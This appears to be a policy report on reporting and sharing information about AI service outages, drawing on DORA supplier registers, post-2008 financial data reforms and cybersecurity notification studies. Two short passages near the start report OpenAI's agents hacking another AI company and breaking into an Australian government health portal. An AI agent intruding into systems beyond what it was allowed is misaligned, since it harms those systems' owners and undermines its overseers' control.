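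Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. Participants in the CISA meetings warned that the proposed definitions would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that more than 30,000 organizations would fall under the rule only because of their size. The agency reasonably asked critics to suggest objective criteria. For AI services, the share of failed requests and the length of the outage would be easy to measure.

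Participants also worried that an agency collecting descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses would become an attractive target for attackers. CISA said it was open to narrowing what reports must contain. A first report about an outage rarely needs to describe such weaknesses.

The hardest complaint to answer is that organizations report to an agency and hear nothing back. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, says that "one organization's detection is another's protection", and in November the agency revised its voluntary form to help it connect related incidents. But the form covers malware, hacking, deception and insiders, and describes incidents in terms of attackers' methods, so an engineer reporting a failed cooling pump could fill in little of it.

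Companies also notice what happens to those that report. When OpenAI reported its agents' hack of another AI company, perhaps without having to, the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation may well have been justified, but other companies will weigh it more heavily than any benefit when deciding whether to report voluntarily.

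The authorities were also slow to publish the DORA figures, which came out on 3 June 2026, more than 15 months after the payment failure of February 2025. They mentioned two events that affected many firms in May 2025 but didn't say what they were. An authority that wants candid reports should tell each sender within hours whether others have reported the same problem, and publish the main causes every quarter. It also needs a staffed contact point that AI companies know about. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox.

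## What finance did after 2008 to find shared exposures

Incident reports reach an authority only after something has failed. To know beforehand which organizations would fail together, someone has to map what they depend on. Financial authorities had no such map in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. They built parts of one in the following years and have been extending it to technology suppliers since 2025.

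### What nobody could add up

Before the US passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, neither Lehman nor AIG had to tell any regulator how much it had borrowed or how exposed it was to its trading partners, as Abbe, Khandani and Lo explain in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011). AIG had an unusually concentrated position in credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a borrower fails to repay. Money market funds, which many savers considered almost as safe as bank deposits, held Lehman's bonds. A regulator with figures from the whole industry might have noticed both dangers in time.

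Financial firms knew little more than the regulators did. Ali, Haldane and Nahai-Williamson (2012) write in *Towards a common financial language*, a Bank of England paper, that very few firms, and possibly none, could quickly add up their own exposures. Many banks also knew too little about the firms they traded with, and even less about whom those firms traded with. Flanagan (2012) recounts in *Trade Tags Edge Ever Closer* that many institutions struggled to work out what they stood to lose after Lehman collapsed.

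Part of the difficulty was that the same company could be recorded under different names. Suppose one desk at a bank recorded a claim of $40 million on "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)", another recorded $25 million on "LBIE", and a third recorded $30 million on "Lehman Bros. Holdings". A search for "Lehman" would miss the $25 million claim. The bank would also need to know that the first two names referred to one company and the third to its parent, because the two companies went through separate insolvencies and would repay different fractions of what they owed.

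*The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps*, a 2009 report by the IMF and FSB to the G20 governments, concludes that a lack of statistics did not cause the crisis but did affect how it unfolded, because events caught markets and policymakers unprepared. A bank that can't tell which others have lost money on Lehman has a reason to stop lending to all of them.

People lacked usable information for several reasons. Some data was missing, such as the amount of borrowing by lightly regulated firms. Some was unusable because a bank's own systems could not combine it. Figures on banks' cross-border exposures came too late to help, and some data went unused because officials did not know it existed. The AI outages of 3 September 2026 involved similar problems. Nobody outside Anthropic knew where its failed machines were, while SpaceX's public filing had described the Memphis lease months earlier.

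### The repairs

| Repair | Problem | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Data Gaps Initiative (2009) | Missing and late statistics | A program of 20 recommendations for countries and international bodies | Each country has to supply its own data |
| Legal Entity Identifier (2012) | Unreadable records | One code for each legal entity | Most companies register only because a rule requires it |
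| Derivatives trade repositories | Missing records of privately negotiated contracts | Databases that regulators can search | Firms filled in early records inconsistently, so regulators struggled to add them up |
| Form PF | Missing data on US hedge funds | Confidential reports on funds' borrowing and investments | Firms that invest a single family's money don't have to file |
| US Office of Financial Research (2010) | Unused data, held by separate agencies | A Treasury office that collects and analyzes data across the financial system | It can study a risk but can't order a firm to reduce it |

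The Data Gaps Initiative called for statisticians to publish ranges as well as totals, because an average can hide a firm in trouble. If ten banks have borrowed an average of 20 times their capital, nine of them could be at 15 and the tenth at 65. The initiative also called for a common template in which the largest global institutions would report their exposures to each sector and country. Nearly two years later, a progress report found broad agreement among national authorities, which ranked connections between financial firms among their highest priorities (FindKnowDo's *FSB* (2011)). Putting the proposals into practice would be harder, since the original report had already warned that confidentiality rules and national laws could stand in the way.

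The IMF and the FSB also worried about "crowded trades", in which large institutions hold the same kind of asset or borrow in the same market. These firms may have no contracts with one another, so a map of who owes what to whom would not connect them. AI providers that rent space in the same data center can likewise share an exposure without having contracts with one another.

A shared exposure can go unnoticed even when every bank's records are complete and accurate, if nobody combines them. Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion from each of six banks to bet on the same shares. Each bank sees a $10 billion position that it could sell if the price fell. But all six would be selling at once, and the price might collapse before they recovered their money. To see the $60 billion total, somebody needs all six banks' data and a single code that identifies the investor in each.

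The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) provides that code. Ali and his co-authors based their case for it on other industries. Grocery companies introduced a common product code in 1974 and later added one for locations. Drug makers can now give each packet a serial number, so they can trace the packets in a defective batch instead of recalling every packet of the drug. Similarly, after a failure in one building, an AI provider could warn only the customers whose requests ran there.

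The comparison is limited because Walmart, another of the paper's examples, can require its suppliers to use its inventory system, but no bank has that much power over its trading partners, so regulators had to require the codes. By about 2020, more than 1.5 million entities in over 200 jurisdictions had registered for an LEI, according to the Bank of England's *Legal Entity Identifiers*. Most were financial institutions, and most had registered to comply with a rule. In 2024, a Bank of England official called the codes "firmly part of the financial system furniture" in a speech that Better Regulation summarizes. AI companies would probably also need a rule, or a large customer's contract, before they adopted a common code for data centers.

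Regulators made the mistake of collecting contracts in the trade repositories before firms had learned to describe them consistently. As a result, they had the data but for years could not interpret much of it. If one firm enters a contract's value in dollars and another in thousands of dollars, for example, the total is meaningless.

### Registers of technology suppliers

The EU has applied the same method to technology. Under DORA, financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and authorities combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share.

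A 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms showed how hard it is to produce clean data. Only 6.5% of the registers analyzed passed all 116 checks (European Supervisory Authorities, 2024), and half of the rest failed fewer than five. Vixio's *EU Authorities Signal DORA Reporting Progress On Track* reports 235,000 individual failures among more than nine million pieces of data, or about 2.5%. That averages more than 200 errors per register, so many firms probably repeated the same few mistakes across many rows.

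Invalid LEIs were among the most common errors in the trial, and they were more common for financial firms than for their suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for DORA*. Banks had been using the codes for about a decade by then. The trial allowed partial registers, but the official filings that began in 2025 had to be complete.

The authorities used those filings to choose which suppliers to oversee directly. They assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that met these criteria could object before the final decision (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). These criteria are better than a ranking by revenue, since a bank may pay very little for a model that checks every payment. Spending does show some concentration, though. *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes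 About Concentration Risk*, a blog post by the software vendor Mitratech, cites a European Central Bank finding that ten suppliers received more than 30% of large banks' outsourcing budgets.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, named in European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025):

| Type | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
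| Data centers | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and financial data | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

Several of these companies sell access to AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer. Neither does the UK's list, which the Treasury began in July 2026 with four cloud companies. A parliamentary committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* leaves open the possibility of designating more companies.

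The EU may act first. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in the future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). Designation would let an overseer inspect Anthropic or OpenAI and demand information, which could settle questions like the one about Memphis.

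The registers could underestimate how many banks rely on an AI developer, because many use its models through another company's software. Suppose 20 banks buy directly from a developer and 50 others use its model inside products from three software suppliers. A count of direct contracts would show 20 banks, but a failure at the developer could affect 70. The authorities therefore also need to know which companies supply the banks' suppliers.

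The list has other gaps. Trade publication A-Team Insight contrasts it with disruptive incidents at companies that are not on it, such as Cloudflare, which had a large outage on the day the authorities published the list. A supplier can disrupt many websites without supporting critical banking functions, so one outage doesn't prove that the authorities chose badly. But a supplier's absence from the list doesn't mean it can do little harm. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators may also have limited control over the cloud companies they did designate. The list names European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, while decisions about global systems may be made in the US.

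Some shared dependencies don't appear in a bank's technology contracts. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Major banks' data centers kept running on generators and their apps still worked, but many customers couldn't reach them because phone and internet networks had failed. Card terminals also ran out of battery (European Supervisory Authorities). An AI provider with its own generators could likewise keep running while its customers are unable to reach it.

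The European authorities plan to link the registers to incident reports. If a dozen banks reported failures at the same supplier, an analyst could look up every other bank that used it and warn those that had not yet noticed a problem. An invalid code in either database would break the link, so the mundane errors in the 2024 trial matter.

### Adding up secrets

AI providers may refuse to give anyone a full account of where their models run. Abbe and colleagues describe a way for companies to calculate a total without revealing their individual figures, even to a trusted organizer.

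Suppose three AI providers rent space in the same data center and want to know how many requests would fail if it went down. Provider A serves 120,000 requests a second from the site, B serves 60,000 and C serves 30,000. Working in thousands, they follow four steps:

1. Each provider splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 999, then calculates the third so that the last three digits of their sum equal its figure. A picks 417 and 906, so its third share is 797. The three add up to 2,120, which ends in 120.
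2. Each provider keeps the share it calculated and privately sends one random share to each of the others.
3. Each adds up the three shares it now holds and publishes the last three digits.
4. Anyone can add the three published numbers and take the last three digits again.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 120 | 797 | 417 | 906 |
| Shares of B's 60 | 352 | 620 | 88 |
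| Shares of C's 30 | 745 | 233 | 52 |
| Published | 894 | 270 | 46 |

The published numbers add up to 1,210, so the total is 210, or 210,000 requests a second. This works as long as the true total is below 1,000. B learns nothing about A's figure from the 417 it received, because A was equally likely to send 417 whatever its figure was.

In a group this small, the total reveals information about individual members, as combined figures for spare capacity do. A can subtract its own 120 and learn that B and C serve 90 between them. If A and B share their figures with each other, they can work out C's, and no method can prevent this.

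The method also can't detect a lie. If C enters 0 instead of 30, the total is 180 and nobody notices. Abbe and colleagues argue that privacy removes the main reason to lie, but they accept that inspections and penalties would still be necessary. An AI provider might still lie to make the total look small, so that regulators would leave the site alone. An auditor could compare C's entry with its traffic logs without showing either to A or B.

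A total also hides concentration, which was the G20's objection to averages. The 210 could be 70 from each provider or nearly all from one. The group could run the method a second time on the squares of the figures, keeping more digits, and calculate a standard measure of concentration:

concentration = (120² + 60² + 30²) ÷ 210² = 18,900 ÷ 44,100 = 0.43

Three equal providers would score 0.33, and a single provider 1. But in a group of three, this second result reveals most of the private information. A now knows that the other two figures add up to 90 and their squares to 4,500. Only 60 and 30 fit, although A still can't tell which belongs to B. The method suits large groups much better, and Abbe and colleagues say it would be extremely fast even with several thousand participants. A thousand customers could use it to add up their dependence on one AI provider.

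Customers choosing a backup want to know instead whether two providers use the same sites. Abbe and colleagues offer a related method that counts the shared sites without revealing which they are. Each provider goes down a common list of sites, writing 1 for each site it uses and 0 for the others. The method multiplies the two entries for each site and adds the results. However, a provider could cheat by writing 1 for one site and 0 for all the others. A total of 1 would then reveal that its rival uses that site.

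The demonstration used figures the Federal Reserve had already published on property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. It showed that the arithmetic works, but not that companies would use it for confidential data.

### What a register of AI compute would need

A legal entity identifier (LEI) identifies a company, not a building, so outage records also need site codes, which would have to work more like the grocery industry's location codes. Each building should have a code that stays the same when its name or owner changes. The record for that code should list the owner's and operator's LEIs, the building's campus, and its separate power and cooling systems.

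A register would then connect services to those codes. This is what one entry might contain:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider A's LEI | Whom to contact |
| Service | Its largest chat model | Which customers would notice a failure |
| Location | Building 2, power system B | Whether two services share a building or only a campus |
| Share of the service's requests handled there | 40% | How serious a failure would be |
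| Capacity to move elsewhere | Half of those requests within 30 minutes | How long customers might wait |
| Suppliers behind the site | Landlord, network carrier, power company | Shared weaknesses one level down |
| Notice period | 90 days | How soon the entry could become wrong |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026 | Whether anyone should still rely on it |

Both the landlord and the tenant should file an entry, so that mistakes can be found by comparing the two. Providers should update the register whenever they move a large share of their traffic, because an annual filing could list a building they stopped using months ago. Software should reject invalid codes on entry, so that the person typing them can correct them.

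The complete register would be valuable to attackers and rivals, so a neutral coordinator should hold it. Customers could ask whether two services depend on the same building, power system or network, and get a yes or no. The coordinator would have to limit such questions, because someone who could ask about every pair of services could reconstruct much of the register.

Data on sites and suppliers would still miss the AI equivalent of a crowded trade, which is many customers planning to switch to the same backup. Suppose 200 large customers of Claude have each chosen ChatGPT as their backup, and each would send it 500 requests a second. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together these customers would send OpenAI another 100,000 requests a second within minutes of a Claude outage. Large customers should register their chosen backup and the traffic they would move to it, and the coordinator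 could give each provider the total.

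## What cybersecurity shows that sharing achieves

Finance's registers show that authorities can map shared suppliers, but it is too early to know whether the maps prevent failures. Cybersecurity has better evidence because researchers have run experiments that warned some organizations of a danger and compared them with others that got no warning. AI outages differ from the dangers in those experiments because there may be no attacker, customers usually have nothing to patch, and a warning may be useful for only a few minutes.

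### Messages, actions and harm

A sharing organization can measure how much it shares, whether recipients act on the information, and whether harm falls. The amount shared doesn't prove that recipients act or that harm falls, though people often treat it as proof of both. For example, the yearly totals for Automated Indicator Sharing don't show how many attacks it stopped. Evidence about whether sharing reduces harm is rare. Jackson's *How Do We Know What Information Sharing Is Really Worth?*, a RAND report mostly about policing and counterterrorism, notes a lack of evaluations and "passionate arguments" on both sides.

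A simple formula shows how far apart the measures can be:

incidents prevented = recipients × share who act because of the warning × chance of harm otherwise × share of that harm the action prevents

Suppose 1,000 companies receive a warning and 130 of them fix the problem because of it. If 5% of those 130 would otherwise have suffered an attack and the fix works nine times in ten, the warning prevents about six attacks. An annual report could truthfully cite 1,000 warnings, 130 repairs or six prevented attacks.

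### Do recipients act?

The best-known experiment followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public on 7 April 2014. Nearly three weeks later, researchers found 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable. They set aside those whose owners probably had no way to patch them and looked up email contacts for most of the rest. On 28 April, they emailed a random half of the 4,648 contacts a list of their vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions. They emailed the other half on 7 May.

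After eight days, 39.5% of the half of operators emailed first had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. That is a 47% increase, or about one extra operator patching for every eight emailed. The researchers chose at random which operators to email first, so the emails almost certainly caused the difference. But an operator counted as soon as it had patched one machine, so the result overstates how much of the problem went away.

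Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) report in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* that all 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about the flaw. Some thought their own checks had missed the machines on the list. Customers of an AI provider could similarly know that Claude is down but not which of their own tasks use it through another company's software. A list of affected products would help them more than another general alert.

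The speed of the response is less encouraging, since only 20.6% of the first group had begun to patch within a day. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI could have had about an hour's warning. An operator could act within an hour only if it had already decided what to do.

Later trials compared ways of sending a warning. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) contacted thousands of organizations about several kinds of weakness. Warnings worked best when they went directly to each network's listed contact, rather than through national response teams, and included the details in the message. Even so, most recipients did nothing, many repairs were incomplete, and repeat messages had no further effect.

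Many warnings never reach anyone. In the campaign described in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), only 5.8% of 35,832 reports arrived. About 40% of the reports that owners read led to a fix, so at most about 2% of all reports led to one. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, blame spam filters, distrust and reluctance to make repairs. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of web hosting companies, suggests that researchers build a shared database of contacts. A handful of AI providers could build one quickly, but they would have to keep it current.

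Maass and colleagues got much better results by making the message hard to ignore. They found 4,754 German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without a privacy setting the law required. They collected the owners' addresses by hand, then randomly varied the sender, the wording and whether the message came by letter or email. Letters from a university law group about the legal problem led 76.3% of owners to fix it, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about visitors' privacy. The law group's reminder letters all mistakenly mentioned fines, which may have raised its result.

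The sender's reputation alone may matter less. In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (2015), Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues sent nearly identical reports about 240 infected websites from an unknown individual, a university or an established anti-malware group. The reports increased clean-up, but those from the university and the anti-malware group worked no better than those from the individual. Each sender reported only about 80 websites, which may have been too few to detect a small difference.

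Measuring what warnings achieve requires a comparison group, because some organizations would have acted anyway. In 2023 the agency CISA began warning organizations about weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit. According to The National CIO Review, 852 of its 1,754 notices that year were followed by a patch, another safeguard or the device going offline. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, checked shipping companies, ports and related organizations in March and November 2026. By November, about half of the serious weaknesses had disappeared, whether or not the organization had received a private report.

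| Warning | Time allowed | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed emails | 8 days | 39.5% of contacts had begun | 26.8% had begun |
| German website notices, all types | About two months | 56.6% of owners | 9.2% of owners |
| CISA's ransomware notices | Not stated | 49% of notices | Not measured |
| French maritime reports | About eight months | 52% of serious weaknesses | 54% of serious weaknesses |

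The French result is too weak to show that warnings are useless. Vallet and Monnier did not choose the recipients at random, and some organizations in the unwarned group may have received reports too. They could recheck only 79 weaknesses, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 24 percentage points worse to 20 points better. That range includes the 13-point improvement after Heartbleed.

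The same mistake is possible with outages, because services recover whether or not anyone shares information. If ten customers receive a warning and are working again an hour later, the warning may have made no difference.

A provider can also use methods that do not depend on anyone reading a message. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes an earlier campaign in which an internet provider's emails had no observable effect on customers with infected devices, while disconnecting the devices until their owners cleaned them achieved a high repair rate. Disconnecting customers would make no sense during an AI outage, but a provider can automatically instruct customers' software to wait ten minutes before retrying. This works even if the duty engineer is asleep, as long as the software follows the instruction.

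### Does pooling reveal anything new?

Companies that sell threat information appear to see very different signs of attack. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators of attack from two leading vendors and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

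One explanation is that each vendor sees very little. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 hostile addresses and have 30 in common. If both vendors find addresses at random and independently, the second has found about 3% of those the first knows about, and so probably about 3% of all that exist:

total = 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,300

A customer that bought both feeds would have 1,970 addresses, nearly twice as many as from one feed, but would still miss 94% of the total.

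Alternatively, the vendors may watch different regions or industries. In that case the 1,970 addresses could be nearly all there are, and pooling would fill most of each vendor's gaps. Errors would also reduce the overlap, since two vendors are unlikely to list the same harmless site by mistake. The overlap figure cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the low overlap for the 22 shared groups makes specialization less likely to be the full explanation.

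AI providers' logs would have almost no overlap either, but for the simpler reason that each company records its own machines. Combining the logs is valuable if it helps answer a question that no company can answer alone, such as whether Claude and Grok lost the same power supply.

Pooling information adds little when members mostly repeat what is already available. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that mostly collected information from existing industry sources. Other defenses had already identified 58.4% of the web domains on the coalition's blocklist when it added them, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19.

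The coalition did better on COVID-19, its own subject, where other defenses already covered only 25.1% of the domains. But only 140 to 360 of every 10,000 entries concerned COVID-19, and about 105 to 270 of those were new. An AI group that reposted status pages would repeat the coalition's mistake of sharing what was already available elsewhere. Its members should contribute what only they know, such as the failed site and the expected repair time.

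Automation can find some warnings sooner. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media in several languages for signs of attacks. Of 1,126 items that also appeared in six public feeds, the system found 18.7%, or about 210, before the feeds did. This is evidence that it detects threats earlier, but not that it reduces successful attacks. Similar software could detect complaints about an AI service within minutes, but the complaints wouldn't reveal the cause if users don't know it.

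Early warnings should also be tested for false alarms. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, compared 54 attacks with 12 weaknesses or advisories that led to no publicly reported harm. Two types of public source covered 92.6% of the attacks, but this is not the share that a defender could have predicted. The team included an attack only if some public source had published a relevant sign by the day it happened, and they also counted information published afterward.

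The comparison with 12 harmless cases is more useful. The main US database of software flaws had entries for 11 of them, while the US government's alerts about active threats covered none. With only 12 cases, the alerts' true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Among alerts published by the day of the attack, the median lead time was 32 days. Failures such as a broken cooling pump rarely come with a month's warning, but a group sharing information about AI outages can use the same method by recording warnings that were not followed by an outage.

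### Does harm fall?

US laws that require companies to tell people about stolen data offer one of the few tests of what disclosure achieves, because states adopted them at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used that variation to estimate that the laws reduced reports of identity theft by about 6%. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007 and found a reduction of only 2%. The effect is small enough that the estimate depends heavily on the data and method.

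Companies may also have become more careful. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. This result is stronger because a disclosure law should make more breaches visible and raise the count. Still, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out that the laws differ in whether companies must tell a regulator and who can enforce the rules. An average across the laws could therefore hide a few that work well.

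Disclosure laws work partly by threatening a firm's reputation, and that threat applies whether or not an attacker caused the failure. AI providers would feel the same pressure. Because customers already notice large outages, disclosure would change providers' behavior mainly by revealing what they can currently hide, such as a cause they had been warned about or a series of near misses.

### Careful firms are more likely to join

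No controlled study appears to have tested whether joining an ISAC reduces attacks or outages. A simple comparison of members and nonmembers would mislead. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful and have a 5% chance of a breach each year, while the rest have a 15% chance. If 80% of the careful firms join and 20% of the others do, 7% of members will have a breach, compared with 13% of nonmembers. Membership would seem to nearly halve the risk even if joining had no effect.

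Published comparisons can easily leave it unclear whether sharing improves security. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, graded 159 members of RH-ISAC, the retail industry's information-sharing center, according to the center. A good average grade could mean that the center helps its members, or that retailers with capable security teams are more likely to join.

Fees can also change who belongs. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that the Multi-State ISAC passed 5,000 members in 2026 under a new paid model. Before that model began, the Center for Internet Security was covering services for more than 19,000 organizations, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Organizations that pay probably have larger budgets or value the service more, so their advantage over those that don't is probably not all due to the ISAC.

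A better method is to compare changes in organizations after they join with changes in nonmembers over the same period. Researchers did this for hospitals that joined networks for exchanging patient records, and also used a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. Temple University (2025) reports a 35% reduction in breach risk, which the researchers attribute to greater spending on security. The hospitals shared records rather than warnings, so the study provides little evidence about alerts, but it suggests that joining a network can lead an organization to improve its own defenses. An AI group could get a similar benefit by requiring members to keep tested backups.

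### What a new scheme should measure from its first day

Financial firms already have something close to an outage warning service. After several incidents at the industry's key suppliers, its ISAC began holding rapid response calls, according to FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review*. An AI group would probably hold similar calls, and it could find out whether they help by recording these measures:

| Measure | How to record it |
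|---|---|
| Time to first useful warning | Minutes from the first failed requests to the first message that recipients can act on |
| Reach | Share of duty engineers who confirm receipt within five minutes |
| Action | What each recipient did because of the warning, and when |
| New information | Share of warnings with a fact that no public source had at the time |
| False alarms and misses | Warnings that no outage followed, and outages that no warning preceded or accompanied |
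| Harm | Failed requests and minutes of lost service at each customer, including those that received no warning |

The group has to define "useful" before it starts counting. On 3 September, a customer that only needed to know something was wrong with Claude waited three minutes for Anthropic's first notice. A customer deciding whether to switch models waited 27 minutes for the list of affected models. The group should record both delays.

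Members can reconstruct the previous year's outages from their logs to give the group a baseline. The group should also tell contributors what happened to their information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gives researchers anonymized feedback on the results of their tips, according to SANS, a security training organization. Similarly, an AI provider would have a reason to share again if it learned that its message had helped 30 customers turn off retries.

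The group can repeat the Heartbleed study's design for advice that isn't urgent. It could send a near-miss lesson to a random half of its customers, wait a week, check how many in each half had made the recommended change, and then send the lesson to the rest. It should never delay a warning about a live outage or a dangerous weakness this way. The group would need about 210 customers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Heartbleed study. A group with only 200 customers in total would have to combine the results from several lessons.
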